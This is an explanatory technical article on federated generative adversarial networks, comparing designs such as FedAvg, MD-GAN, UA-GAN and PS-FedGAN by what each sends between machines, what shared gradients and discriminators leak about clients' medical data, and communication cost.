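# Federated GANs: how generators and discriminators are trained across distributed devices, what it costs to communicate, and what the shared gradients leak

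## What is a federated GAN, and why would anyone train one?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce synthetic data resembling a set of real examples. The generator turns random noise into synthetic samples. The discriminator scores how real each sample looks, and the generator is trained to raise the scores of its samples. In federated learning, several parties train one model while each keeps its own data, exchanging model parameters or gradients (the numbers that determine how each parameter should change) instead of records. A federated GAN is a GAN trained this way.

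Hospitals are the usual case for federated GANs. During a course of radiotherapy, the treatment machine takes quick cone-beam CT scans, which are too noisy for a reliable dose calculation. A generator could convert them into something close to a proper planning CT, but a single hospital has few patients to train it on, and privacy law (GDPR in Europe, HIPAA in the United States) restricts pooling scans from several hospitals. In *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation*, Raggio, Zaffino and Spadea (2026) trained a GAN across three European centres with data from 65, 63 and 63 head-and-neck patients. They tested it on 60 patients from a fourth centre that took no part in training. The mean error there was 75 Hounsfield units (the density scale of CT), against 64 to 86 at the participating centres. This shows that such training works,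 but they simulated the whole federation on one computer and trained no single-centre model for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether it beats training alone.

Kulkarni, Kanhere and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on knee MRI in *Improving Multi-Center Generalizability of GAN-Based Fat Suppression using Federated Learning*. Their GAN produces fat-suppressed images from ordinary ones, which would save scanning time. They trained it on University of Maryland scans alone, on the public FastMRI dataset alone, on both datasets pooled in one place, and on both by federated learning. The scores below measure structural similarity to the true image, where 1 means identical.

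| Training data | Maryland test scans | FastMRI test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland only | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| FastMRI only | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Both, pooled | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Both, federated | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Each single-site model does well on its own site's scans and badly on the other site's. The federated model's score is statistically indistinguishable from the best score on both sites' scans. Federated training therefore gives each site a model that also works on the other site's scans, but not a better model for its own. The absolute scores are poor, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to their small training subset.

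Federation can also give participants a better model than they could train alone, even when they all hold the same kind of data. In *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning* (2020), each participant held a random half of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the quality score rose from 0.40 with one participant to 0.428 with two and 0.456 with six. Six random halves cover nearly the whole dataset, so the extra participants mostly supplied more data.

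Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have replaced GANs as the strongest image generators. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, calls them a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems. They also work well with federated training. Shaji, Kurian and colleagues (2026), in *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion*, trained one on brain MRI across five sites and got results close to those of pooled training. Federated GANs remain in use mostly in medicine. Ceresi, Arroyo Galende and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models Meet Federated Learning*, list 43 federated generative systems for healthcare from 2020 to 2024, 34 of which use a GAN to enlarge small training sets, balance rare diagnoses, translate one type of scan into another or fill in missing values. One reason to keep using GANs is that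 diffusion models need more powerful hardware and generate more slowly.

### The game between the two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game with one objective:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is random noise, G(z) is the synthetic sample the generator makes from it, and E stands for an average. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The left term is high when real examples get high scores, and the right term is high when synthetic samples get low ones. Training adjusts D's parameters to raise the sum and G's parameters to lower it.

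Training alternates between updating the discriminator, D, and the generator, G. Each discriminator update uses a batch of real examples and a batch of samples that G produces from random noise. It computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to D's parameters and takes a step uphill. Each generator update uses fresh noise, computes the gradient of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to G's parameters, and takes a step downhill. Several discriminator steps can precede each generator step; Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. They also recommend training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because early on the discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples with high confidence, log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat, and the generator gets almost no gradient. This change leads to the same end point with much stronger gradients at the start.

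The generator's update uses no real data. Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola (2018), in *MD-GAN*, write the objective as A + B, with A = E[log D(x)] and B = E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]. The generator's parameters do not appear in A, so the derivative of A with respect to them is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of B is the product of two factors: the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to a synthetic sample, which they call the error feedback, and the gradient of that sample with respect to the generator's parameters. Computing the error feedback requires the discriminator, but the second factor requires only the generator, so the two networks can sit on different machines. Real data influence the generator only through the discriminator.

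How much the discriminator can contain follows from a short calculation. Write p(x) for the density of real data and q(x) for the density of the generator's output, and hold G fixed. Each point x then contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the optimal discriminator. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, q equals p and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Substituting the formula into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal, so a perfect generator is the unique optimum. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, neither of which is guaranteed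 in real training.

Rearranging the formula gives p(x) = q(x) · D(x) / (1 − D(x)). Anyone who holds a near-optimal discriminator and can estimate the density of the generator's output can therefore work out where the real data are dense. A client that trains a discriminator on its own records pushes it towards p_k/(p_k + q), where p_k is the distribution of that client's data. Trained discriminators only approximate this optimum, but whoever receives the discriminator, its updates or its outputs may still learn about the client's data.

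### Wasserstein and conditional GANs

GAN training is unstable. The generator's gradient can vanish when the discriminator becomes too good, and the generator can fall into mode collapse, producing a narrow set of outputs whatever the noise. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unrestricted score from a network known as a critic. The gap between the average scores of real and synthetic samples then estimates the Earth-Mover distance, the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability mass, where cost is mass times distance. The estimate is valid only if the critic's score never changes faster than its input does. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, enforce this approximately with a gradient penalty, which gives the variant its name, WGAN-GP:

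critic loss = E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a synthetic sample, and λ is 10. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both this loss and the standard one. At a moderate quality threshold, 147 designs succeeded only with the gradient penalty, none succeeded only with the standard loss, 42 succeeded with both and 11 with neither. The penalty depends on real examples through x̂, but it appears only in the critic's loss, so the generator's update still contains no real data.

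A conditional GAN gives both networks an additional input, such as a diagnosis or an image, and trains the generator to produce a sample that fits it. Both hospital examples above use pix2pix, a conditional GAN whose additional input is a scan. The rule about real data does not hold here, because the generator takes a patient's scan as its input. The generator loss that Raggio and colleagues use also adds 100 times the average difference between the synthetic CT and that patient's real CT. The generator's gradient therefore depends directly on patient data, so both networks are sensitive in image-to-image models of this kind.

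### Federated averaging

The standard way to train across clients (the parties that hold data) is federated averaging, or FedAvg, in which a server coordinates the work in rounds. *FedGAN* (Kamran, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which generates retinal images, applies FedAvg to both networks of a GAN as follows.

1. The server initialises a generator and a discriminator and sends copies to every client.
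2. Each client trains both copies on its own data for a set number of epochs (passes through the data), alternating the two updates as in ordinary GAN training.
3. Each client sends its updated parameters to the server.
4. The server averages the generators and, separately, the discriminators. It weights client k by n_k/n, its share of all the training examples, so the new parameters are the sum over clients of (n_k/n) · θ_k.
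5. The server sends the averages out, and the next round begins.

In the radiotherapy data, the three centres had 57, 55 and 55 training patients, so weighting the centres by patient count gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

In a simpler scheme, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient over its whole dataset and uploads it. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models*, treat FedSGD as a special case of FedAvg and note that FedAvg usually performs better in practice because it does more local work per message. The best amount of local work has to be found by experiment. Raggio and colleagues found that training oscillated with one local epoch per round and was steadier with two or three, but the final errors differed by only 1 to 4 Hounsfield units and no setting was consistently ahead. FedAvg is not specific to GANs, and averaging both networks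 is only one of several possible designs.

Cross-silo federations consist of a small number of organisations, each with substantial computing power and many people's records. Cross-device federations consist of phones or sensors, possibly millions of them, each with little computing power. The hospital studies are all cross-silo, and Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro list cross-device training as an open problem. The setting also affects privacy, because a hospital's update mixes the records of hundreds of patients, whereas a phone's update may describe one person.

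The clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's records are independent draws from the same distribution. Otherwise they are non-IID, which Ceresi and colleagues describe as the norm in healthcare, because hospitals treat different populations with different equipment and protocols. In the brain-scan federation of Shaji and colleagues, 48% of the diagnosed training scans at one site came from people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 18% at another. Such differences cause more trouble when training a generator than a classifier, because a classifier only has to learn which label goes with which input, while a generator has to learn the distribution of the inputs, which is what differs between the sites.

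### Measuring the output

Two metrics recur in this literature, and both rely on Inception, an image classifier trained on photographs. The Inception Score runs each synthetic image x through the classifier to get label probabilities p(y|x), compares them with the average label distribution p(y) over all the synthetic images, and reports exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]). KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. Gulrajani and colleagues reached 7.86 on CIFAR-10 without using labels and 8.42 with them. The calculation uses no real images, and Inception's labels mean little for an MRI scan.

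The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare synthetic images with real ones. It passes both sets through the network, takes the internal features, and measures the distance between the two sets of features from their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower FID values are better, but they are comparable only when the feature network and the reference images are the same. In *Scaling Federated Learning Solutions with Kubernetes for Synthesizing Histopathology Images* (2025), GANs trained across four and ten clients scored between 164 and 246 on tissue images, about the same as centralised training. Shaji and colleagues report values near 0.001 for brain scans, but they take their features from a network trained on 3D medical scans, so the gap doesn't show that their images are better.

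A generator can also achieve a low FID while producing less varied images. The federated model of Shaji and colleagues had a lower FID than their pooled model (0.00114 against 0.00184), but its scans were more alike. The average similarity between pairs of healthy brains was 0.918 for the federated model, 0.905 for the pooled model and 0.896 for real scans. They suggest that a generator that concentrates on typical anatomy produces scans closer to the bulk of the real data, which lowers FID.

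Often the more useful test is whether the synthetic data serve their purpose, and the result can depend on which classifier is trained on them. A ResNet-50 trained only on synthetic tissue images from one of the ten-client generators reached 63% accuracy, against 80% when trained on real images. A vision transformer trained on the same synthetic images reached 84%, against 80% with real ones.

### Who can observe the training

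Even when records stay on site, four kinds of observer may learn something about them, and each receives different information. When clients share both networks, the server receives every client's updated generator and discriminator in every round. The other clients receive only the averages, but in a federation of two, like the knee MRI one, a client that knows the averaging weights can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's parameters exactly. An eavesdropper on the connection gets whatever is sent unencrypted. Raggio and colleagues built encrypted connections into their framework, which protects against eavesdroppers but not against the server. The recipient of the finished generator, perhaps a research group that wants synthetic scans, gets only that network but can draw as many samples from it as it wants.

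Observers also differ in whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows it and tries to learn private data from what it legitimately receives. For example, a curious server could attempt gradient inversion, a search for training samples that would produce the update it observed. A malicious party breaks the protocol. A server might send out altered parameters so that the clients' replies reveal more, and a client might send corrupted updates. Ceresi and colleagues describe an attack in which a few clients poison a shared medical-image GAN with images that carry a trigger patch. A defence that is safe against a curious server may fail against a malicious one.

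Most federated GAN studies in medicine assume the honest-but-curious case or leave the threat unstated. Raggio and colleagues acknowledge that shared updates can leak information but test no defence beyond encrypting the connection. Shaji and colleagues used a GAN-style discriminator to train the autoencoder that compresses scans for their diffusion model. They kept the discriminator at each site throughout training because only the autoencoder was needed afterwards, and this happened to reduce what could leak. Kamran and colleagues send their discriminator to the server every round.

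## Where do the generator and discriminator sit, and what is sent between machines?

Since the discriminator trains on real data, part of its training has to happen on the clients. A generator that takes only noise, or noise and a label, as input can sit on the clients, on the server or on both. Each arrangement needs different messages, and in every design published so far, at least one message depends on the clients' records.

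### Full sharing

In the simplest arrangement, each client trains both networks and the server averages them across clients. Hardy and colleagues built such a system, FL-GAN, as a baseline for their own design. They treat the two networks as a single object and apply FedAvg to it every E epochs, much as Kamran and colleagues do for retinal images.

Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal (2020), in *FedGAN* (a different system from the retinal one, despite the name), also average both networks but count local work in steps instead of epochs. At step n, each client computes a gradient g for its discriminator's parameters w and a gradient h for its generator's parameters θ. It updates both networks at once, using the parameters from step n − 1:

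w_n = w_{n−1} + η_D · g and θ_n = θ_{n−1} + η_G · h

where η_D and η_G are learning rates. Whenever n is a multiple of K, the synchronisation interval, each client uploads w and θ and replaces them with the weighted averages that the server returns.

The server only averages what the clients send and does no training. A client with m records and batches of b takes K = mE/b steps in E epochs. If ten clients split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally, each has 5,000, so one epoch is 500 steps with batches of 10 or 50 steps with batches of 100. A larger K means less traffic. Rasouli and colleagues tried values from 10 to 6,000 on CIFAR-10, and they prove convergence under assumptions that limit how much the clients' gradients differ.

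The generator and discriminator that a client uploads both depend on its records, because the discriminator trains on them directly and the generator trains against that discriminator. Rasouli and colleagues leave adding protective noise to future work.

Full sharing is still in use. In *Conditional GraphGANFed* (2026), which generates molecular graphs, each client trains a generator, a discriminator and a critic and uploads all three every round.

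### Synchronising only one network

Fan and Liu's *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning* compares four strategies to test whether both networks need to be synchronised. In each round the server picks some clients at random. Each client trains for one epoch and uploads both networks, and the server averages the generators and the discriminators separately. The strategies differ only in what the server sends back: both averages, the generator alone, the discriminator alone, or nothing.

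The experiments compared the strategies using two clients with IID data. The metric was the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this share was about 0.99 when the server returned both networks or only the generator, and about 0.8 or lower when it returned only the discriminator or nothing. On CIFAR-10, returning both networks was clearly best, followed by returning only the generator.

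Fan and Liu suggest that a synchronised discriminator improves quickly because it combines what all the clients have learned. In their account, each client's generator cannot keep up, the discriminator rejects nearly everything it produces, and the generator stops learning. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one also fits. Both poorly performing strategies never synchronise the generators, so the final model is an average of networks that have diverged, which can be bad even when each network is good.

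They recommend returning only the generator when communication is a bottleneck, because this could halve the traffic in both directions. But in their published algorithm, clients using this strategy still upload their discriminators, even though no client uses the averaged discriminator. Skipping that upload would not change the generator, and it would keep the discriminator, which trains on real data, on the client.

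### Keeping the discriminator on the client

In *Federated Generative Privacy* (2019), the server gives each client a generator and a critic. Each client trains both, keeps the critic, and submits only the change in its generator through secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result without revealing anyone's input. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) uses the same division for medical images, without the cryptography. The stated reason for keeping the discriminator on the client is that it has direct access to patients' images, so an attacker might recover them by inverting its gradients.

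The generator's parameters are less direct evidence of a client's data, but they still depend on it. Each client's generator learns from a discriminator trained only on that client's records, so the generator's update moves it towards that client's data distribution.

*FedGenSC* (Abou Fares, Al Kakoun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discriminator on the client mainly for stability. The system sends text over noisy radio links. An encoder turns each sentence into embeddings (lists of 128 numbers that represent its meaning), a generator adds a correction to help the sentence survive the noise, and a decoder reconstructs the text. In each round, a client trains the encoder and decoder on its own sentences for three epochs, then freezes the encoder and trains the generator against a new discriminator, which it then discards. Averaging discriminators across ten clients with non-IID text instead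 reduced the word-level accuracy of the reconstructed sentences by 61.8% at one noise level. The paper's explanation is that each discriminator learns a boundary suited to its own client's text, and the average of these boundaries may not suit any client.

Although the discriminator stays home, FedGenSC clients upload plenty of other information:

- the parameters of the encoder and decoder, which train directly on the client's sentences;
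- the generator's parameters;
- a measure of the client's signal quality;
- 20 or so centroids, which are the centres of clusters of the client's sentence embeddings.

The server pools the centroids and sends all of them to every client, and the generator takes the nearest one as an extra input. Centroids are a new kind of message for a federated GAN. If a cluster contains only a few sentences, its centroid may lie close to the embedding of one of them. The generator also takes real embeddings as input, so its gradient depends directly on the client's text. Withholding the discriminator therefore protects the text much less than it would if the generator started from noise.

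*PRISM* (Seo, Han and Yoo, 2025) trains an image generator across clients without a discriminator, so it is not a GAN. All parties share a generator whose random weights never change, and training only decides which weights to keep. Each weight has a score. A client adjusts the scores to bring its synthetic images closer to its real ones, comparing the mean and covariance of features from VGG, an image classifier trained beforehand on public photographs. It then converts each score into a probability, uses that probability to draw a 0 or a 1 for the weight, and uploads only these bits, known as a mask. The mask depends on the real images only through the mean and covariance of their features, and it is much smaller than the parameters of a generator or discriminator. The server averages the clients' masks to estimate new probabilities, converts these back into scores and broadcasts the scores.

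### A central generator: MD-GAN

Hardy and colleagues designed MD-GAN to spare the clients the work of training a generator. The server holds the only generator, and each client holds a discriminator. One training iteration has four steps:

1. The server generates k batches of synthetic samples and sends two of them to each client, one for training the discriminator and one for judging the generator.
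2. The client trains its discriminator for L steps on the first batch and a batch of its own records.
3. The client runs the second batch through the updated discriminator, computes the error feedback for each sample, and sends it to the server.
4. The server combines the feedback from all clients into a gradient for the generator and updates it.

The server can send every client the same samples (k = 1) or up to one distinct batch per client. Generating more batches is more work for the server but makes the feedback more varied, and Hardy and colleagues got better results with more batches. An MD-GAN client has to exchange messages with the server at every generator update, whereas an FL-GAN client can train alone for an epoch.

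#### Why the feedback is enough

Suppose there are N clients, each judging b samples. Write x_{n,i} = G(z_{n,i}) for the i-th sample that client n judges, where z_{n,i} is the noise behind it. The generator's loss is

J = (1/(N·b)) · Σ_n Σ_i log(1 − D_n(x_{n,i}))

Now change one generator parameter, w_j, slightly. The discriminators stay fixed during this step, so J changes only because the samples change. The chain rule gives

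∂J/∂w_j = (1/(N·b)) · Σ_n Σ_i e_{n,i} · ∂x_{n,i}/∂w_j

where e_{n,i} is the gradient of log(1 − D_n(x)) with respect to x, taken at x = x_{n,i}, and the dot stands for a sum over all the pixels. This e_{n,i} is the error feedback. It contains one number for each number in the sample, so 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. The client computes this factor and the server computes the other. The result is exactly the gradient that the server would have obtained with all the discriminators on its own machine.

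Suppose the generator has one parameter, G(z) = w·z with w = 1.5, and the noise is z = 2, so the sample is x = 3. The client's discriminator computes 0.5x − 1 and applies the sigmoid function to get a probability. For x = 3 it computes 0.5, and D(x) = 0.62. The feedback is −D(x) times the slope 0.5, which is −0.31. The server multiplies this by ∂x/∂w = z = 2 and gets −0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.56 and the same noise now gives x = 3.12, which the discriminator scores higher. The machines exchange only x and the feedback, not w, z or the discriminator's parameters 0.5 and −1.

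#### What the feedback contains

No real record appears in the error feedback, but it depends on real data through the discriminator. For a discriminator that ends in a sigmoid, as most do, the feedback equals −D(x) times the gradient of log(D/(1 − D)). For an optimal discriminator, D/(1 − D) is p_n/q, the ratio of the client's density to the generator's, and so

e = −D(x) · ∇ log(p_n(x)/q(x))

The server moves each sample against this gradient, towards places where the client's data are denser relative to what the generator already produces. The feedback trains the generator because it gives the server this direction, which is also information about the client's data. The server receives separate feedback from each client and chooses the points at which the client computes it.

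Papers disagree about whether the synthetic samples sent in the other direction are safe to share. *Federated Split GANs* (2022), another design with a central generator, treats them as harmless because they are fake. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments* (Tawfilis, Amer and colleagues, 2025) objects that synthetic images reflect the distribution of the data behind them, and that even the server shouldn't have them. The samples are noise at the start of training and reveal nothing, but the objection gets stronger as the generator improves, because a successful generator reproduces the clients' combined distribution.

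#### Swapping discriminators

A discriminator that trains for too long on one client's records overfits to them, so in MD-GAN each client sends its discriminator's parameters to another randomly chosen client every E epochs and continues training the discriminator it receives. Clients send these parameters directly to each other, not through the server. In experiments with more than ten clients, each with a small share of MNIST, swapping improved the results, though in one setting the gain in FID was marginal.

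In MD-GAN, clients swap discriminators with each other and never send them to the server. A client therefore receives a complete discriminator that was just trained on another client's records. If the clients are competing hospitals, they may mind this more than uploading to a server they jointly appointed.

Hardy and colleagues compared MD-GAN with FL-GAN on data split at random. With fully connected networks on MNIST, FL-GAN did not converge, and MD-GAN scored better than a GAN trained on all the data in one place. With convolutional networks, the two scored about the same on MNIST, and MD-GAN scored better on CIFAR-10. Each MD-GAN client did about half as much computation as an FL-GAN client.

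### Other ways to use a central generator

#### Combining the clients' scores

MD-GAN simply averages the clients' feedback. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Federated GANs with Theoretical Guarantees*, argue that this favours whatever the clients' datasets have in common. In their design, UA-GAN, the server tries to reproduce the discriminator that would have resulted from pooling the data. It uses each discriminator's odds, D/(1 − D). If client j's discriminator is optimal, its odds equal p_j/q. Weight the clients by their shares of the data, π_j, and the sum is

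Σ_j π_j · p_j/q = p/q

where p is the density of the pooled data. These are the odds of an optimal discriminator trained on everything. Averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't give this result.

Here the server needs every client to score the same samples, so it sends one batch to all of them. Each client trains its discriminator on that batch and its own records, then returns the discriminator's score for each sample, D_j(x), and the gradient of that score with respect to x. The server needs both to differentiate the combined odds. The clients never swap discriminators. In the conditional version, which generates images of a requested class, the server also has to know how common each class is at each client, and Zhang and colleagues assume that this is public.

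The method's claimed privacy guarantee rests on updating the generator using only gradients on synthetic images, but this shows only that no real image leaves the client. If the discriminator is near-optimal, the server can use its score to compute p_j/q at any point it chooses, so the server learns more than it would from MD-GAN's feedback.

#### Clients that leave

Hospitals may join a federation for a while and then leave, taking their discriminators with them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed TDGAN for this case in *Learn distributed GAN with Temporary Discriminators*. Its conditional generator makes an image from noise and either a label or a mask, such as the outline of a tumour.

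1. The client picks labels or masks from its own data and sends them to the server.
2. The server generates an image for each one and sends the images back.
3. The client trains its discriminator to tell these images from its real ones.
4. The client sends a second batch of labels or masks, receives new images, and returns the error feedback on them.
5. The server updates the generator with the feedback from all the clients now online, weighted by the size of their datasets.

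To stop the generator from forgetting the clients that have left, the server keeps their labels and masks, and a copy of the generator from before the current clients joined. It feeds both generators the same stored mask and the same noise, and penalises the squared difference between their images. Qu and colleagues call this penalty the reminding loss.

The test used three simulated hospitals that joined one after another. The first had microscope images of cell nuclei, and the second and third had two different types of brain MRI. After each hospital joined, a segmentation model trained only on synthetic images was scored on how well its outlines matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. On nuclei images, the score was 0.76 when only the first hospital had taken part. After the third had joined, it was still 0.76 with the reminding loss, but 0.18 without it.

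The memory depends on real annotation masks that the server keeps after the client that owns them has left. Qu and colleagues describe the local discriminator as a shield between the sensitive data and the server, but it doesn't protect the masks, which clients send unaltered. A tumour outline is much less revealing than the scan it came from, but it is still patient data. TDGAN is the only design here in which part of the real training data leaves the client unprocessed.

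#### Averaging discriminators on the server

Clients can also send the server the discriminators themselves. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), the clients train the discriminator by federated averaging and the server updates the generator on its own. Any differential privacy applied to the discriminator carries over to the generator.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (*A New Distributed Method for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2021) propose two schedules for this design. In both, the server sends the current generator and discriminator to the clients. Each client generates synthetic samples, trains the discriminator for five steps on these and its real data, and uploads the updated discriminator. The server averages the discriminators, weighting each by its client's batch size.

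In the serial schedule, the server waits for the newly averaged discriminator and then trains the generator against it for five steps. In the parallel schedule, the server trains the generator against the old discriminator while the clients are still working. The server and clients must then use the same noise, so each client shares the seed of its random-number generator with the server. A parallel round takes less time, but training needs more rounds. In a simulated wireless network with ten devices, the serial schedule converged faster than both the parallel schedule and FedGAN, which were about equally fast. Ren and colleagues attribute the serial schedule's advantage to the smaller upload, as each device sends one network instead of two.

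For privacy, the server is in the same position as in full sharing, because it receives each client's discriminator before averaging. It also has the parameters the client started from, and the difference between the two is the learning rate times the sum of the client's gradients over its local steps. If a client took only one step, the server could divide this difference by the learning rate to get the gradient. In the parallel schedule, the server also has the noise and the generator, so it could compute the part of that gradient due to synthetic samples and subtract it, leaving the gradient on the client's real batch. Five local steps make this harder, because the later gradients depend on intermediate parameters that the server never receives.

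*Federated Split GANs* also averages the clients' discriminators, but it keeps the generator on the server, which sends out synthetic images. It is meant for people who own several weak devices. Each client splits its discriminator among its own devices according to their computing power, so the extra messages this creates stay within one household or organisation.

### Growing the same generator in two places

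Wijesinghe, Zhang and Ding (2023), in *PS-FedGAN*, want the server to have a copy of each client's generator without anyone sending it. The server uses these generators to make synthetic data, on which it trains a classifier. Before training, each client agrees with the server on a generator architecture and a secret seed, and both sides use the seed to produce the same initial weights. Then, at each step t:

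1. The client draws noise z_t and random labels l_t, and trains its discriminator on real images and on its generator's output.
2. It sends the server the updated discriminator together with z_t and l_t.
3. The client updates its generator against this discriminator, using z_t and l_t.
4. The server makes the same update to its own copy.

The client's and server's copies of the generator start out equal and stay equal. If they are equal at step t, both sides compute the same samples from the same noise and the same scores from the same discriminator, so they get the same gradient and the copies are equal at step t + 1. This works only if both sides use the same optimiser and handle any randomness inside the networks in the same way, and if every message arrives. The server keeps a separate generator for each client and never averages them.

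Wijesinghe, Zhang and Ding assume an honest server and an attacker who listens to the connection. The attacker gets the noise, the labels and the discriminator, which trains on real data, but not the generator, which never receives real data. In their tests, attackers who started from slightly wrong weights could not reconstruct the generator. Two consecutive messages show how the discriminator changed after a single batch, which is close to a gradient on that batch. The server ends up with a generator that imitates only one client's data, whereas a server that averages across clients gets one that imitates all clients' data.

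### Splitting the computation

A client may be too weak to train even a discriminator. Wijesinghe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *UFed-GAN*, leave it only the part of the calculation that needs real data. The discriminator's objective has one term for real examples and one for synthetic ones, and the gradients of the two terms simply add up, so two machines can each compute one:

1. The server, which holds a generator and a discriminator for each client, sends the client the discriminator.
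2. The client runs one batch of real data through it, computes the loss and the gradient with respect to the discriminator's parameters, and sends both back.
3. The server runs a batch of synthetic data through the same discriminator and computes the gradient for that batch.
4. The server adds the two gradients, updates the discriminator, and then trains the generator against it.

The client never receives a generator or a synthetic sample, but the message it sends is the most exposed of any design that shares neither records nor labels. It is the gradient on a single batch of real data, with no synthetic data mixed in and no local training steps to obscure it. Gradient inversion attacks start from exactly this kind of gradient. Wijesinghe and colleagues again consider an eavesdropper who intercepts the gradients and tries to train a generator from them, but they do not consider a server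 that tries to invert the gradients it receives.

In HuSCF-GAN, by Tawfilis and colleagues, each client keeps the first and last layers of both the generator and the discriminator, and the server runs the layers in between. They call this arrangement U-shaped because the calculation goes from the client to the server and back. For each batch, the client runs its first layers and sends the resulting activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to the server. The server runs the middle layers and returns their activations, and the client finishes the calculation. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random change, chooses where to cut each network so that slow devices get fewer layers.

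A combined forward and backward pass takes four transmissions per client. A full iteration takes sixteen, because it needs one such pass through the generator and three through the discriminator (one each for real data, synthetic data and the generator's update).

Every few epochs, the server also averages each client's activations on real data in the discriminator's middle layer and clusters clients whose averages are similar. It then averages the client-side layers within each cluster, giving more weight to clients that have more data and whose activations are closer to those of the rest of the cluster. The server needs no labels for this because it can use the activations to identify clients with similar data.

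No real image, synthetic image or label leaves a client, so Tawfilis and colleagues present the design as meeting strict limits on data sharing. But for each real image, the client sends the server the activations computed by the discriminator's first layers. When a weak device keeps only one layer, the activations come from a single layer applied to the original image. How much they reveal depends on the layer, so a limit on sharing raw data doesn't by itself determine how much leaks.

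### Who receives what

The table lists the messages that a client computes from its real data or from a network trained on that data. A generator or its samples can also carry information from one client to another once training has progressed, but the table omits this because it applies to every design.

| Design | Who holds the generator | Who holds the discriminator | Messages that depend on real data | Who receives them |
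|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL-GAN and FedGAN | Every client; the server averages | Every client; the server averages | Parameters of both networks | Server; other clients get the averages |
| Generator-only sharing, as in *Federated Generative Privacy* | Every client; the server averages | Its own client only | Generator updates | Server, through multi-party computation |
| FedGenSC | Every client; the server averages | Its own client, which discards it each round | Parameters of the generator, encoder and decoder; centroids of embeddings | Server; every client gets the centroids |
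| PRISM | Every client and the server | Nobody | Random mask of bits | Server; other clients get scores from the average |
| MD-GAN | Server | Clients, which swap them | Error feedback; discriminator parameters at each swap | Server gets the feedback; another client gets the discriminator |
| UA-GAN | Server | Its own client only | Scores of synthetic samples and their gradients; class proportions | Server; the class proportions are public |
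| TDGAN | Server | Its own client only | Real labels or masks; error feedback | Server, which keeps the labels and masks |
| Ren and colleagues | Server, which sends copies to clients | Every client; the server averages | Discriminator parameters | Server; other clients get the average |
| PS-FedGAN | Client and server, as identical copies | Client, which sends a copy to the server | Discriminator parameters after every step | Server and any eavesdropper |
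| UFed-GAN | Server | Server, which sends a copy to the client | Loss and gradient on one real batch | Server and any eavesdropper |
| HuSCF-GAN | Split between client and server | Split between client and server | Activations of real images; gradients; parameters of the client's layers | Server; clients in the same cluster get averaged layers |

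## How much data has to be sent?

Total traffic is the size of a message multiplied by the number of messages. The designs differ so much in both that the one with the smallest messages can send the most data. Under full sharing, each message is as large as the two networks together, regardless of how much data the client holds. With a central generator, the message grows with the batch size and the size of each sample.

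### Message size

Each parameter is usually sent as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ResNet18, a modest image network whose 11 million parameters take up about 40 MB. Networks for simpler data can be far smaller. *GraphFedMIG* (2025), which uses a GAN to balance rare classes in graph data, exchanges a generator, a discriminator and a set of typical feature vectors using only 0.089 MB per round.

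With a central generator, message size depends on the size and number of images in a batch. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, or about 12 KB, and a 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528. Hardy and colleagues compare the larger image with GoogLeNet, a classifier for images of that size with fewer than 6.8 million parameters. A batch of 45 such images contains about as many numbers as the network has parameters. Hardy and colleagues estimate that MD-GAN sends smaller messages than FL-GAN for batches of up to about 400 images on CIFAR-10 and 550 on MNIST, but the message sizes they list for CIFAR-10 imply a limit nearer 750.

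### How often the messages travel

Rasouli and colleagues give the average traffic of full sharing, per client and training step, as

2 × 2M / K

where M is the size of one network and K is the synchronisation interval. One factor of 2 is for the two networks, which they assume are about the same size, and the other is for the two directions. Dividing by K spreads each exchange over the steps between averagings.

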